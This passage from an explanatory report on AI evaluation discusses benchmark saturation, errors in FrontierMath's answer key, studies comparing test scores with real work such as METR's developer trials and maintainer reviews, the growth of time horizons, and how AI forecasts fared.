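With scores of 92% and 90%, the test is very highly saturated by one calculation and only slightly saturated by the other. With 92% and 88%, the gap is three ordinary standard errors, which chance would rarely produce, but the default still rates the test as highly saturated. The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation because it uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so five models tied at 30% would get an index of 1.

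Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks, chosen mainly from developers' reports and widely cited papers. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, including 14 with very high saturation. Widely used tests are probably overrepresented, so the result doesn't mean that half of all benchmarks are saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions instead, the ranking stayed similar (correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

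A benchmark's age and number of questions predicted saturation most consistently. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, although this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, but this is partly because of how the index is calculated, since more questions mean a smaller standard error and a larger R.

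Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but this is weak evidence against secrecy because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Tests written by experts seemed to last longer than others of the same age, and the study cites ARC-AGI as one that had remained unsaturated. But by September 2026, OpenAI's table listed five models on the original version, ARC-AGI-1, all scoring 97.5% or 98.5%.

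### Mastery, stalled progress and worthless tests

A perfect score on a test doesn't prove that a model has mastered the ability the test is meant to measure. OpenAI uses two tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, to measure whether models can turn known software flaws into attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. Someone who saw only the ExploitBench score might think the model had no room to improve.

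Models can keep improving after a benchmark saturates. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, which left its successor, Astra, little room to score higher. Astra scored 96.0% on that test, but on Terminal-Bench Science it scored 64.6%, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 22.4%. Saturation also makes models look more alike than they are. Gemini 3.8 Flash was less than a point behind Astra on GPQA Diamond, but scored 19.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, compared with Astra's 57.9%.

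A saturated benchmark can still be useful, though some readers dismiss it as worthless. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of research on AI evaluation, points out that saturation weakens conclusions drawn from small gaps but doesn't prove a benchmark invalid. If the best models score 95% and a new, cheaper model scores 60%, that large gap still shows that the cheaper model is worse at these questions. And if the questions represent a task well, near-perfect scores suggest that models can now do the task.

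### Faulty questions and the true ceiling

Errors in a benchmark's answer key may keep a good model's score well below 100%. If 10 of 100 answers in the key are wrong, a model that solves every question correctly scores 90%. Readers might then conclude that it fails one question in ten, or that AI has hit a limit. A score of 97% on that test would be suspicious, because the model would have to match at least seven of the wrong answers.

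FrontierMath had many more faults than that. In *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (September 2026), the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported that OpenAI had found more errors than expected while testing its models, and that Epoch AI then had two AI models search for doubtful problems and mathematicians review them. In May, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the search had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version of June 12 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems.

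In Tier 4, the top tier, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. If none of those 19 gave credit for a correct solution, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the old version. The true ceiling was probably higher, because not every flaw prevents a correct solution from earning credit. Still, a model that leveled off at 65% or 70% might have been close to solving every problem that credited a correct solution.

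The faults also affect older conclusions about what models could do. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled many attempts by models such as GPT-5 to estimate how much of the benchmark they could solve at all. The later audit corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in the three lower tiers, so some problems that seemed out of reach may have been faulty rather than too hard.

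SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, is another case. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of its frequently failed tasks had automatic checks that rejected working solutions. Such faults make models look weaker, but the same test can also have leaked questions, which make them look stronger. Nobody can tell from the score alone whether the two effects cancel out.

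### From 5% to 97.6%

When Epoch AI released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Professors and postdoctoral researchers had written most of the problems, often by condensing several weeks of research into one question with an answer that a program could check. According to 量子位, all the models together had solved only three problems, partly by relying on correct assumptions they hadn't justified, and Epoch AI warned on its website that AI might not solve some of them for decades. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no model had solved.

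That score corresponds to 40 problems out of 41. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that the corrected tier has 43 problems, two of which are public and don't count toward the score. Each of the other 41 is worth 2.4 points, so small differences between published scores mean little. 量子位 gives 90.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI's table gives 87.8%, a difference of one problem.

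The simple margin formula also fails for scores this close to 100%, because it puts the upper end of Astra's interval above 100%. A standard alternative, the Wilson interval, gives about 87% to 99.6%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%, or 36 of 41, and even that gap of nearly ten points is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The margins matter only for estimating how the models would do on other problems like these, since we already know that Astra solved 40 of these 41.

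The rise from about 5% is strong evidence that models became much better at hard mathematics problems with checkable answers. It is far too large to be luck, and the corrections can't explain it, since 31 of the original 50 problems needed no change. Leaked answers are also unlikely to explain it, because Astra missed only one problem and so must have solved nearly all of those that Epoch AI had kept from OpenAI. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University who wrote the last unsolved problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but Astra's solution was close to his own.

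The rise doesn't show that models became 20 times better at mathematics. If most problems on a test are about equally hard, scores stay near zero until models can solve problems of that difficulty, then climb quickly. Steady improvement can therefore look like a sudden leap, whereas on a test with a wider mix of difficulty, the same improvement would have raised scores more gradually.

A near-perfect score on problems with known answers also doesn't show how a model will do on problems nobody has solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 open conjectures, chosen from the list of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four models solved none.

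Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose less steeply. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI created this set of 2,500 expert questions because older tests were saturating, according to Epoch AI. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported in *Humanity's Last Exam* that the best model scored 8% in early 2025. By September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 65.0%, according to the table OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra. With 2,500 questions, the margin of error on that score is less than 2 points, so chance explains almost none of the rise. But the newer score is for a model with tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the improvement in the model itself.

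Despite its name, Humanity's Last Exam covers particular academic questions, and doing well on it is different from doing well on FrontierMath. In the same table, Astra led Fable 5.1 by almost ten points on FrontierMath Tier 4 but trailed it on Humanity's Last Exam, 57.2% to 65.0%. These scores don't show how well either model would do paid work.

### Low scores on new tests

In July 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that the best model had solved 6.3% of Tier 4 and that most leading models had solved none of it. The headline fairly described those results, but it would have been a mistake to read them as a lasting limit.

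New tests often start with low scores by design. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam results* says the exam was designed to challenge the world's most advanced models. Suppose current models can answer 60 of 100 expert-written questions, and the test makers keep only the 40 that the models fail. The first published score will be close to zero, although the models could answer most of the original questions. The low score reflects how the test makers chose the questions as well as what the models can do.

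A score near zero hides progress, just as a score near the ceiling does. If two models both score 0%, one may be close to solving many of the problems and the other far from it. The first might need only a small improvement to reach 20%, but nobody could predict that from its score. Partial credit or easier versions of the same problems would show progress earlier.

Scores rose fast on two famous tests, but they may not rise on every test. Still, a low first score isn't enough to show a lasting limit, because Akhtar and colleagues classed over 40% of the benchmarks less than two years old as saturated. Better evidence would be a score that stays low across several generations of models, on questions that experts have checked, when the models have good tools and large budgets.

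The 3% on the Erdős problems doesn't yet meet that standard. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that requiring proofs in Lean may substantially understate mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument and still fail to formalize it. They also note that OpenAI announced in May 2026 that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous Erdős problem. We can't infer a success rate from that announcement, because companies rarely announce the problems their models fail to solve. The new benchmark measures a success rate on 68 problems, under one budget, in one month.

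## Comparisons of test scores with real work

A test with flawless questions and a narrow margin of error can still be a poor guide to performance in a job if the job consists of different tasks. Task-distribution mismatch is the difference between the tasks in a test and the tasks a reader wants to know about.

Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice. A test based on this fault would give a model the code, a description of the problem and a program that checks whether the problem is fixed. An employee of the shop might write the same ten lines of code as the model, but would also have to notice that several complaints had one cause, ask the payments team which of two systems was right, and avoid breaking a report that the accountants run every month.

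METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic grading, unlike most real work. In a note for METR, Kwa explains that better design can't easily remove this mismatch. Any task that a program can grade can also be used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the scores. AI companies train heavily on such tasks, so to avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do. METR also mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. A suite chosen this way could show faster progress than a random sample of the same work, because it leaves out tasks that seemed out of reach.

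METR never presented its scores as a measure of usefulness. When it introduced the time horizon in March 2025, it warned that models couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as a remote executive assistant's.

### Experienced developers with and without AI

Researchers can measure usefulness more directly by timing people doing their normal work with and without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues did this for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), with 16 developers who had contributed for years to large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, which averaged about two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

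The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%.

This result is compatible with METR's own chart, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour. The horizon is based on how long tasks take a newcomer, and these developers knew their projects extremely well. In METR's small comparison of maintainers with contractors, the maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster, so a maintainer's two-hour task might take a newcomer ten hours or more. The horizon therefore gave no reason to expect that the model could do such tasks alone, and even less reason to expect a particular time saving for a person who works alongside the model, writes instructions for it and checks its code.

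The opposite mistake is to cite the 19% as proof that AI doesn't help programmers. The trial covered 16 people, mature projects and tools from early 2025. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a hackathon with more than 100 coders. METR helped run it to collect data on software written from scratch, where nobody has years of familiarity with the code.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. It published the results in February 2026.

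| Group | Time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) judges that newer models probably do speed developers up materially, and that the trial underestimates the speedup. A literal reading of the last row would suggest only that AI had gone from harmful to almost useless.

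One reason is that developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by declining. Suppose AI halves the time for 50 of a developer's 100 tasks and doesn't affect the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer holds back 40 of the tasks that AI would have halved, the trial includes only ten tasks with a saving and 50 without, and the measured saving is about 8%.

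The other reason is that many developers now run several AI agents at once. If two tasks take an hour each and the developer works on both during the same hour, timing each task separately shows no saving, although the developer finished twice as much. The confidence intervals don't account for either problem. Both problems also affect the comparison between the trials, so the change from 19% longer to 18% shorter among returning developers can't be used to measure progress.

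### Code that passes tests but not review

Automatic grading is a separate reason that test scores differ from real work, and researchers can isolate its effect by keeping the task and changing the grader. In August 2025 METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two of the projects in its first trial. The model's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. When METR's researchers read the code, they found none that a maintainer could have accepted as it was, because of missing documentation, inadequate testing or poor style. They estimated that fixing the code that passed would take 20 to 30 minutes per task, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task.

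METR followed this with a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by AI models and said whether they would accept them. They also reviewed 47 changes by human developers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know which changes were written by AI models and which by humans.

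The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so rejections partly reflect how strict or inconsistent reviewers are. METR corrected for this by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 68%. For example, if maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, the corrected rate is 50%. After the correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests, and the models' scores were about 24 percentage points lower than with automatic grading.

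*AI time horizons double every seven months* (2026), an online summary of METR's research, reports that maintainers rejected half of the passing changes for code quality and violations of convention. It leaves out that some of the rejected changes also failed to do what they were supposed to do or broke other code. The models also had only one try, whereas a human developer would normally revise the change after getting the maintainer's comments. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do. A company would be wrong to read a SWE-bench score as the share of bugs a model can fix unaided, but discarding every rejected change may waste code that needed only half an hour of repair.

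### Messier tasks and other fields

In its original study, METR checked its own task suite for mismatch with real work by scoring the longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as mistakes that can't be undone, limited resources, and surroundings that change during the task. The average task had 3.2 of these features, and none had more than eight. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15.

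Models did worse on the messier tasks than the tasks' length predicted. Each additional messiness feature lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. This trend can't be extended to tasks with 15 features, because the suite contains no such tasks and the predicted success rate would soon fall below zero. But success clearly falls as messiness increases, and the suite covers only the less messy half of the scale.

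Horizons vary far more between fields. In July 2025 METR applied its method to existing benchmarks in other areas, often using rough estimates of how long tasks take humans. Horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, while horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a website, were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR's Kwa attributes the short horizons partly to poor perception. He estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

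In these cases the software horizon overstates what models can do elsewhere, but Mertens and colleagues, in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (April 2026), found a case where it understates what they can do. They chose more than 3,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalog of occupations that a model could do with text alone, and collected over 17,000 judgments from people who work in those occupations. In the second quarter of 2024, models did tasks that take people about three to four hours well enough about half the time. OpenAI's o1, which came out later that year, had a horizon of 39 minutes on METR's tasks.

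Different standards probably explain part of this. Having a worker judge whether a memo is minimally sufficient is more lenient than having a program reject code for one wrong output. The tasks also came in writing, with no colleagues to consult, so they share some of the tidiness of METR's suite.

Mertens and colleagues also found that success declined much more gradually with task length than it does on METR's suite, where it drops steeply. Success improved steadily over time at all lengths, rising from about 50% to about 65% on the three-to-four-hour tasks by the third quarter of 2025.

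With a slope that flat, a time horizon is nearly useless as a summary. Raising a model's success rate from 50% to 65% adds 0.62 to its log-odds. If the log-odds fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, that gain doubles the horizon once, from 3.5 hours to about 7. If they fall by only 0.1, an invented figure for a flat slope, the same gain doubles the horizon about six times, to around 250 hours. The model with the flatter slope would look far better on a chart like METR's, although both models gained the same 15 points on the tested tasks.

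### Research tasks at OpenAI and Google

AI companies have begun to publish results on work their employees give to models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) reports that coding agents are speeding up the company's research but still perform unevenly. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

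A 46% success rate implies a 50% horizon of very roughly two to four hours for this work. On METR's suite, the horizon is about a work week, 10 to 20 times as long. Both organizations measured software and AI research, so a difference in field can't explain the gap.

If OpenAI's task lengths are the hours taken by employees who already know the code, rather than by newcomers, that familiarity could account for much of the gap between the two horizons, even if the tasks don't differ. Comparing the horizons requires converting the human times first, and no one has a reliable rate for doing so.

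Naam's ratios, which compare horizons at 80% success, have the same problem and some others. Faisal gives the horizons as 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI, but lists the ratios in the reverse order, so readers would match Google with 33 and OpenAI with 41. Naam also publishes a second pair of ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. The first pair compares the companies' horizons with estimates for the same models, while the second uses an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models available on September 1. Google's own horizon is about nine minutes in both calculations, so the choice of comparison alone makes its gap four times as large.

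One objection Naam answers is that some of the tasks may have been impossible. Employees can ask for things that the data don't permit or that require access the agent lacks, whereas test makers try to remove such tasks. Even a few impossible tasks would greatly shorten a horizon at 80% success. Suppose 15% of tasks at every length are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, a model then has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, it reaches 94% only on tasks a fifth as long as those on which it reaches 80%. Impossible tasks belong in an estimate of how much work employees can hand over, because employees will go on assigning them, but not in a measure of the model's ability.

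No model met the standard for employees in Hong's trial at Epoch AI. The results were only pass or fail, so they do not show how much the models' unfinished work would have helped a person.

### Tasks that need judgment

METR has tried to build some of the missing kinds of work into its tests. In June it evaluated Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and one open-ended research task. METR (2026) found that the model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved, but occasionally misread nuanced instructions. On the research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to put first. METR concluded that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects that last several weeks.

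METR (2026) used five tasks to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 in September. One was a speed contest in training a small language model on a limited budget, where a program can measure the result. Another, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, uses a dataset of arguments that people have rated for quality. METR (2026) kept these two kinds of evidence separate when it later assessed Claude Mythos 5.2. It called that model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", and thought it unlikely, though it was uncertain, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

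For the November update, Kinniment and colleagues had models score philosophical arguments and design AI evaluations. The models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. METR's grade for the evaluation designs rose within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar", the grade Opus 5.5 received.

The press summaries change this in small ways that add up. Newsroom America wrote that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, while Faisal wrote that none was good enough for METR to use. These are different claims, because a design too flawed to run can still contain a useful idea. The one-line description of Faisal's article goes further, stating that on judgment-heavy work "no model cleared the bar", although the article itself quotes METR's grade for Opus 5.5, which is just above the bar. Neither article explains how a design can be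 above the bar and still not be useful. METR's bar may be lower than its standard for work it would adopt.

The title of METR's update describes the relevant capabilities as both rapidly improving and harder to measure. Both news headlines report the progress on checkable tasks, but for judgment they mention only that models lag or fail.

METR's results don't establish Faisal's other conclusion, that AI is improving far more slowly at work that nobody can check. A change of grade can't be compared with three or four doublings of a time horizon, because they have no common scale. There are also few judgment tasks, and as METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review, such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

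### Overstated and understated usefulness

The maintainers' reviews and the companies' internal results support Nathan Witkin's objection in Transformer that METR's tasks are unrealistic. They don't support his claim that the chart is useless, because a test can be too easy and still rank models correctly.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between how models do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. If so, even a test with perfectly realistic tasks would overstate AI's usefulness for a while. A hospital whose software can draft every discharge letter saves little until it decides who signs the letters and who is responsible for mistakes.

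A mismatch between tests and real work can also make a model look less useful than it is, most clearly on large software projects with exact specifications. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler, a program that turns code in the C programming language into instructions a computer can run. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost about $20,000. The compiler had 100,000 lines of code and could compile the Linux operating system, though the code it produced was inefficient and it relied on an existing compiler for one step.

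Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Nobody timed a person building the compiler, but if it would take 1,000 hours, METR's curve with a slope of 0.6 would give the model about a 2% chance of success. One published success doesn't disprove that figure, because people rarely write about projects that fail. But MirrorCode, a benchmark with a fixed set of tasks, provides a second case, in which Opus 4.7 rebuilt a program that would take a person weeks. Both projects had a precise standard that the models could check their work against any number of times, which most month-long work lacks. Carlini had existing test collections for C compilers, and a model in MirrorCode can compare its program's behavior with the original's.

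Cotra's alternative explanation is that a month-long software project is rarely one continuous piece of work and often consists of many smaller tasks that agents can do in parallel. By METR's definition, a project that splits this way is closer to many short tasks than to one long one. The compiler would then be consistent with a 12-hour horizon, and a reader would be wrong to take 12 hours as the largest *project* the model could finish.

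How much a project can be split depends partly on the people in charge. Carlini spent much of his effort on the tests and on the setup that kept the agents from interfering with one another. A company could similarly shrink the mismatch without a better model by writing better specifications for some of its work. It is much harder to see what the specification would be for negotiating a contract or choosing a research direction.

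### Level and trend

For a forecaster, the size of the gap between tests and real work matters less than whether it grows. Suppose the horizon on a test doubles every four months and the horizon on real work is 32 times shorter. Since 32 is five doublings, real work is 20 months behind the test, and it will stay 20 months behind if both horizons double equally fast. But if the horizon on real work doubles only every eight months, the ratio rises from 32 to 256 within two years, and a forecaster who adds 20 months to every date will be wrong by a growing margin.

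The older comparisons mostly suggest that performance differs in level but improves at a similar rate. On METR's first suite, models improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half, with no sign of a plateau. In the July 2025 comparison of fields, time horizons for visual computer use were very short but were growing about as fast as those for software. If horizons double every four months, a gap of 40 to 100 times amounts to a delay of roughly two years. Tesla's self-driving software was an exception, with a horizon that doubled about every 20 months.

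Newer evidence suggests that the trend may differ too, at least since companies began to rely on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of the four measures it examined. All three focus on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and Epoch AI cautions that progress on other work may not have sped up as much. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no speedup, but Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for it and could easily have missed one.

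The maintainers' reviews support the same conclusion. Models' scores rose about 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly under maintainers' review than under automatic tests. METR is less sure of this figure than of the 24-point gap because it is based on a handful of models. Mertens and colleagues likewise found steady gains across occupations and no sudden surge, though on a different scale.

Naam's claim that the gap is widening is harder to assess because Naam compares OpenAI's internal horizon with forecasts. If the forecasts predicted growth that was too fast, this gap would widen even if tests and real work improved at the same rate. To rule out that explanation, Naam would need METR's measured horizons for the same models in the same months. The four months from June to October are also a short period for establishing a trend, especially since the mix of tasks can change as employees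 learn to trust an agent and give it harder ones.

Even within software, the choice of tasks affects the recent trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the trend as "somewhat sensitive to task composition" after new tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. By comparison, errors in the human timings changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried. Replacing software tasks with managing people or running a clinic could plausibly change the doubling time more than the new software tasks did.

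The evidence therefore shows that the level of AI performance on real work differs greatly from what test scores suggest, and that the direction of the difference depends on the work. It also gives some reason to suspect that progress is slower outside checkable tasks. To settle whether it is, researchers would have to run the same judgment tasks on several generations of models and have people grade the results without knowing which model produced them. METR has only a year of grades on its evaluation-design task, and Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

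## The record of extrapolated trends

By late 2026, people could compare early extrapolations of METR's trend with later measurements. Most forecasts of test results had been too low, but many bold predictions about jobs and general intelligence had been too high.

### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025, METR published the paper that introduced the time horizon (Kwa et al., 2025). METR reported that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up in 2024, but the evidence for a speedup was thin. When METR left out its set of very short tasks, growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the long-run rate.

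In January 2026, METR recalculated the trend with its larger task suite, version 1.1. It reported doubling times for both the old and new suites, so readers can roughly separate the effect of newer models from the effect of new tasks.

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (1.9 doublings a year) | 196 days (1.9), using old estimates for the earliest models |
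| Since 2023 | 165 days (2.2) | 131 days (2.8) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days (3.4) | 89 days (4.1) |

The widely quoted "four months" is a doubling time of 131 days, which is 0.9 more doublings a year than the long-run trend. Starting the count in 2023 accounts for 0.3 of those extra doublings, and the new tasks account for the other 0.6. For models since 2024, about two thirds of the increase comes from newer models and one third from the new tasks. The fall from seven months to four therefore came mostly from the change of tasks, but progress since 2024 looks faster on either task suite.

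This split is approximate because the two calculations used slightly different sets of models and METR had also changed the software that runs its tests. When METR ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0. METR judged that the software explained only a small share of the overall change.

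Faisal, citing The Information, gives the November 2026 figure as a doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is an acceleration from January's 131 days for models since 2023 but a slowdown from the 89 days for models since 2024. Kinniment and colleagues had also added much longer tasks, so the two published figures aren't enough to tell how much of the change came from new models. New tasks alone had shortened the doubling time by a fifth in January, more than the whole drop from 131 days to 110.

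The original chart showed a doubling every seven months, but Faisal and Newsroom America both write that it showed one every four. Readers who don't notice the error will think the trend has hardly changed since 2025.

### One year from a five-hour horizon

The formula for extending the trend is short:

future horizon = present horizon × 2^(months ahead ÷ doubling time)

Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 with a horizon of about 5 hours. The table extends that value at three different rates.

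| Doubling time | After 10 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 13 hours | 16 hours | 54 hours |
| 4 months | 28 hours | 40 hours | 320 hours |
| 3.6 months | 34 hours | 50 hours | about 500 hours |

A year later the reported value was about a work week, or roughly 40 hours, which matches the four-month row. But METR plots models by release date, and GPT-6 Astra was already out in September, about ten months after Opus 4.5. Measured between release dates, the horizon doubled about every 3.3 months. Doubling every seven months would have given only 13 to 16 hours.

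The 5-hour and 40-hour figures come from different task suites, and human times for the newest tasks are mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. If such an error affected only the newer suite, the true value for the 40-hour figure could be as low as 17 hours, close to the value in the seven-month row. An equal error in both suites would cancel out.

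METR's first extrapolation was too slow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. Growing from there to 40 hours takes 5.3 doublings, which at seven months each would have taken until spring 2028. Models reached 40 hours about a year and a half earlier.

### How forecasters did

On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast what the longest 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because growth might have sped up, and gave 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Seven weeks later, after METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she wrote that her forecast already felt "much too conservative" and changed her guess to over 100 hours.

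The 40 hours reported for Astra in November are 1.7 times Cotra's January median and right at her 80th percentile, so her January forecast was too low, but not wildly so. Her March figure is at least 2.5 times the reported value, but it could still prove roughly right. If the 40 hours are dated to September, a doubling every 3.6 months gives nearly 80 hours by the end of December. Cotra also doubted that METR could build tasks hard enough to check her forecast.

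Sequoia's forecast from the same day, that agents would work reliably on day-long tasks by 2028, also looks too slow. The 80% horizon had reached 3 hours by April 2026 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Even if it doubled only every seven months, the rate Sequoia used, it would reach 8 hours by about February 2027.

Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own answers to LEAP (a panel that forecasts AI progress) and a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers.

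| Question | Typical forecast | Todd's own forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | below 23% | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% | not given | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of leading AI companies at the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $225 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
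| When AI solves an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | about 2054 | 7% chance by December 2027 | apparently September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, forecast the $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. They and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders promised within six months happened in six to 18 months.

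He gives two reasons for his own misses, which included the rise on FrontierMath. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the slow trend and the fast one. Cotra's 24 hours was a similar compromise. Choosing a midpoint is sensible when it's unclear which trend will hold, but the forecast will be wrong if either trend continues. He also treated a rise from 10% to 12% on a test as equal to a rise from 2% to 4%. Given the pattern of past progress, a rise from 10% to 20% was the better comparison, because it is also a doubling.

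The rows of the table are not independent tests, because a single acceleration in 2024 would make forecasters underestimate the time horizon, the programming score and the revenue. The review is therefore good evidence that forecasters missed this acceleration, but much weaker evidence that they generally underestimate AI.

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, erred the other way. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July 2026. The result depends on how they average. In the original grading, counting each prediction separately instead of grouping them by category gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Revenue exceeded the scenario's forecast of $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, with Anthropic earning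 around $65 billion.

Optimists did much worse on a list of prominent predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by August, and only one, an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. The other four predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents that year. The site selects the most prominent predictions, and five cases are too few for a meaningful success rate. It also counts a forecast that comes true six months late as a miss. Still, three of the four misses were about whole jobs or general intelligence, while Todd's questions were mostly about test scores and revenue.

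### One model mistaken for a new trend

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. In *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong thread, the commenter β-redex called this strong evidence against the faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027*, which reached 4 hours at the end of that year. β-redex was right to doubt the date, but the 80% horizon reached 3 hours by April 2026. If it doubled every four months, it would have reached 4 hours in June. The curve was about half a year too early, a much smaller error than GPT-5 alone suggested.

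ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, used the same model more cautiously. He had thought an 8-hour horizon by August 2025 was possible, and GPT-5 reached just over 2 hours. Instead of judging the trend by that gap, he compared whole periods and found a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. He concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but not by a large margin. METR later raised GPT-5's own horizon by 55% when it changed the tasks, which is worth two and a half months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

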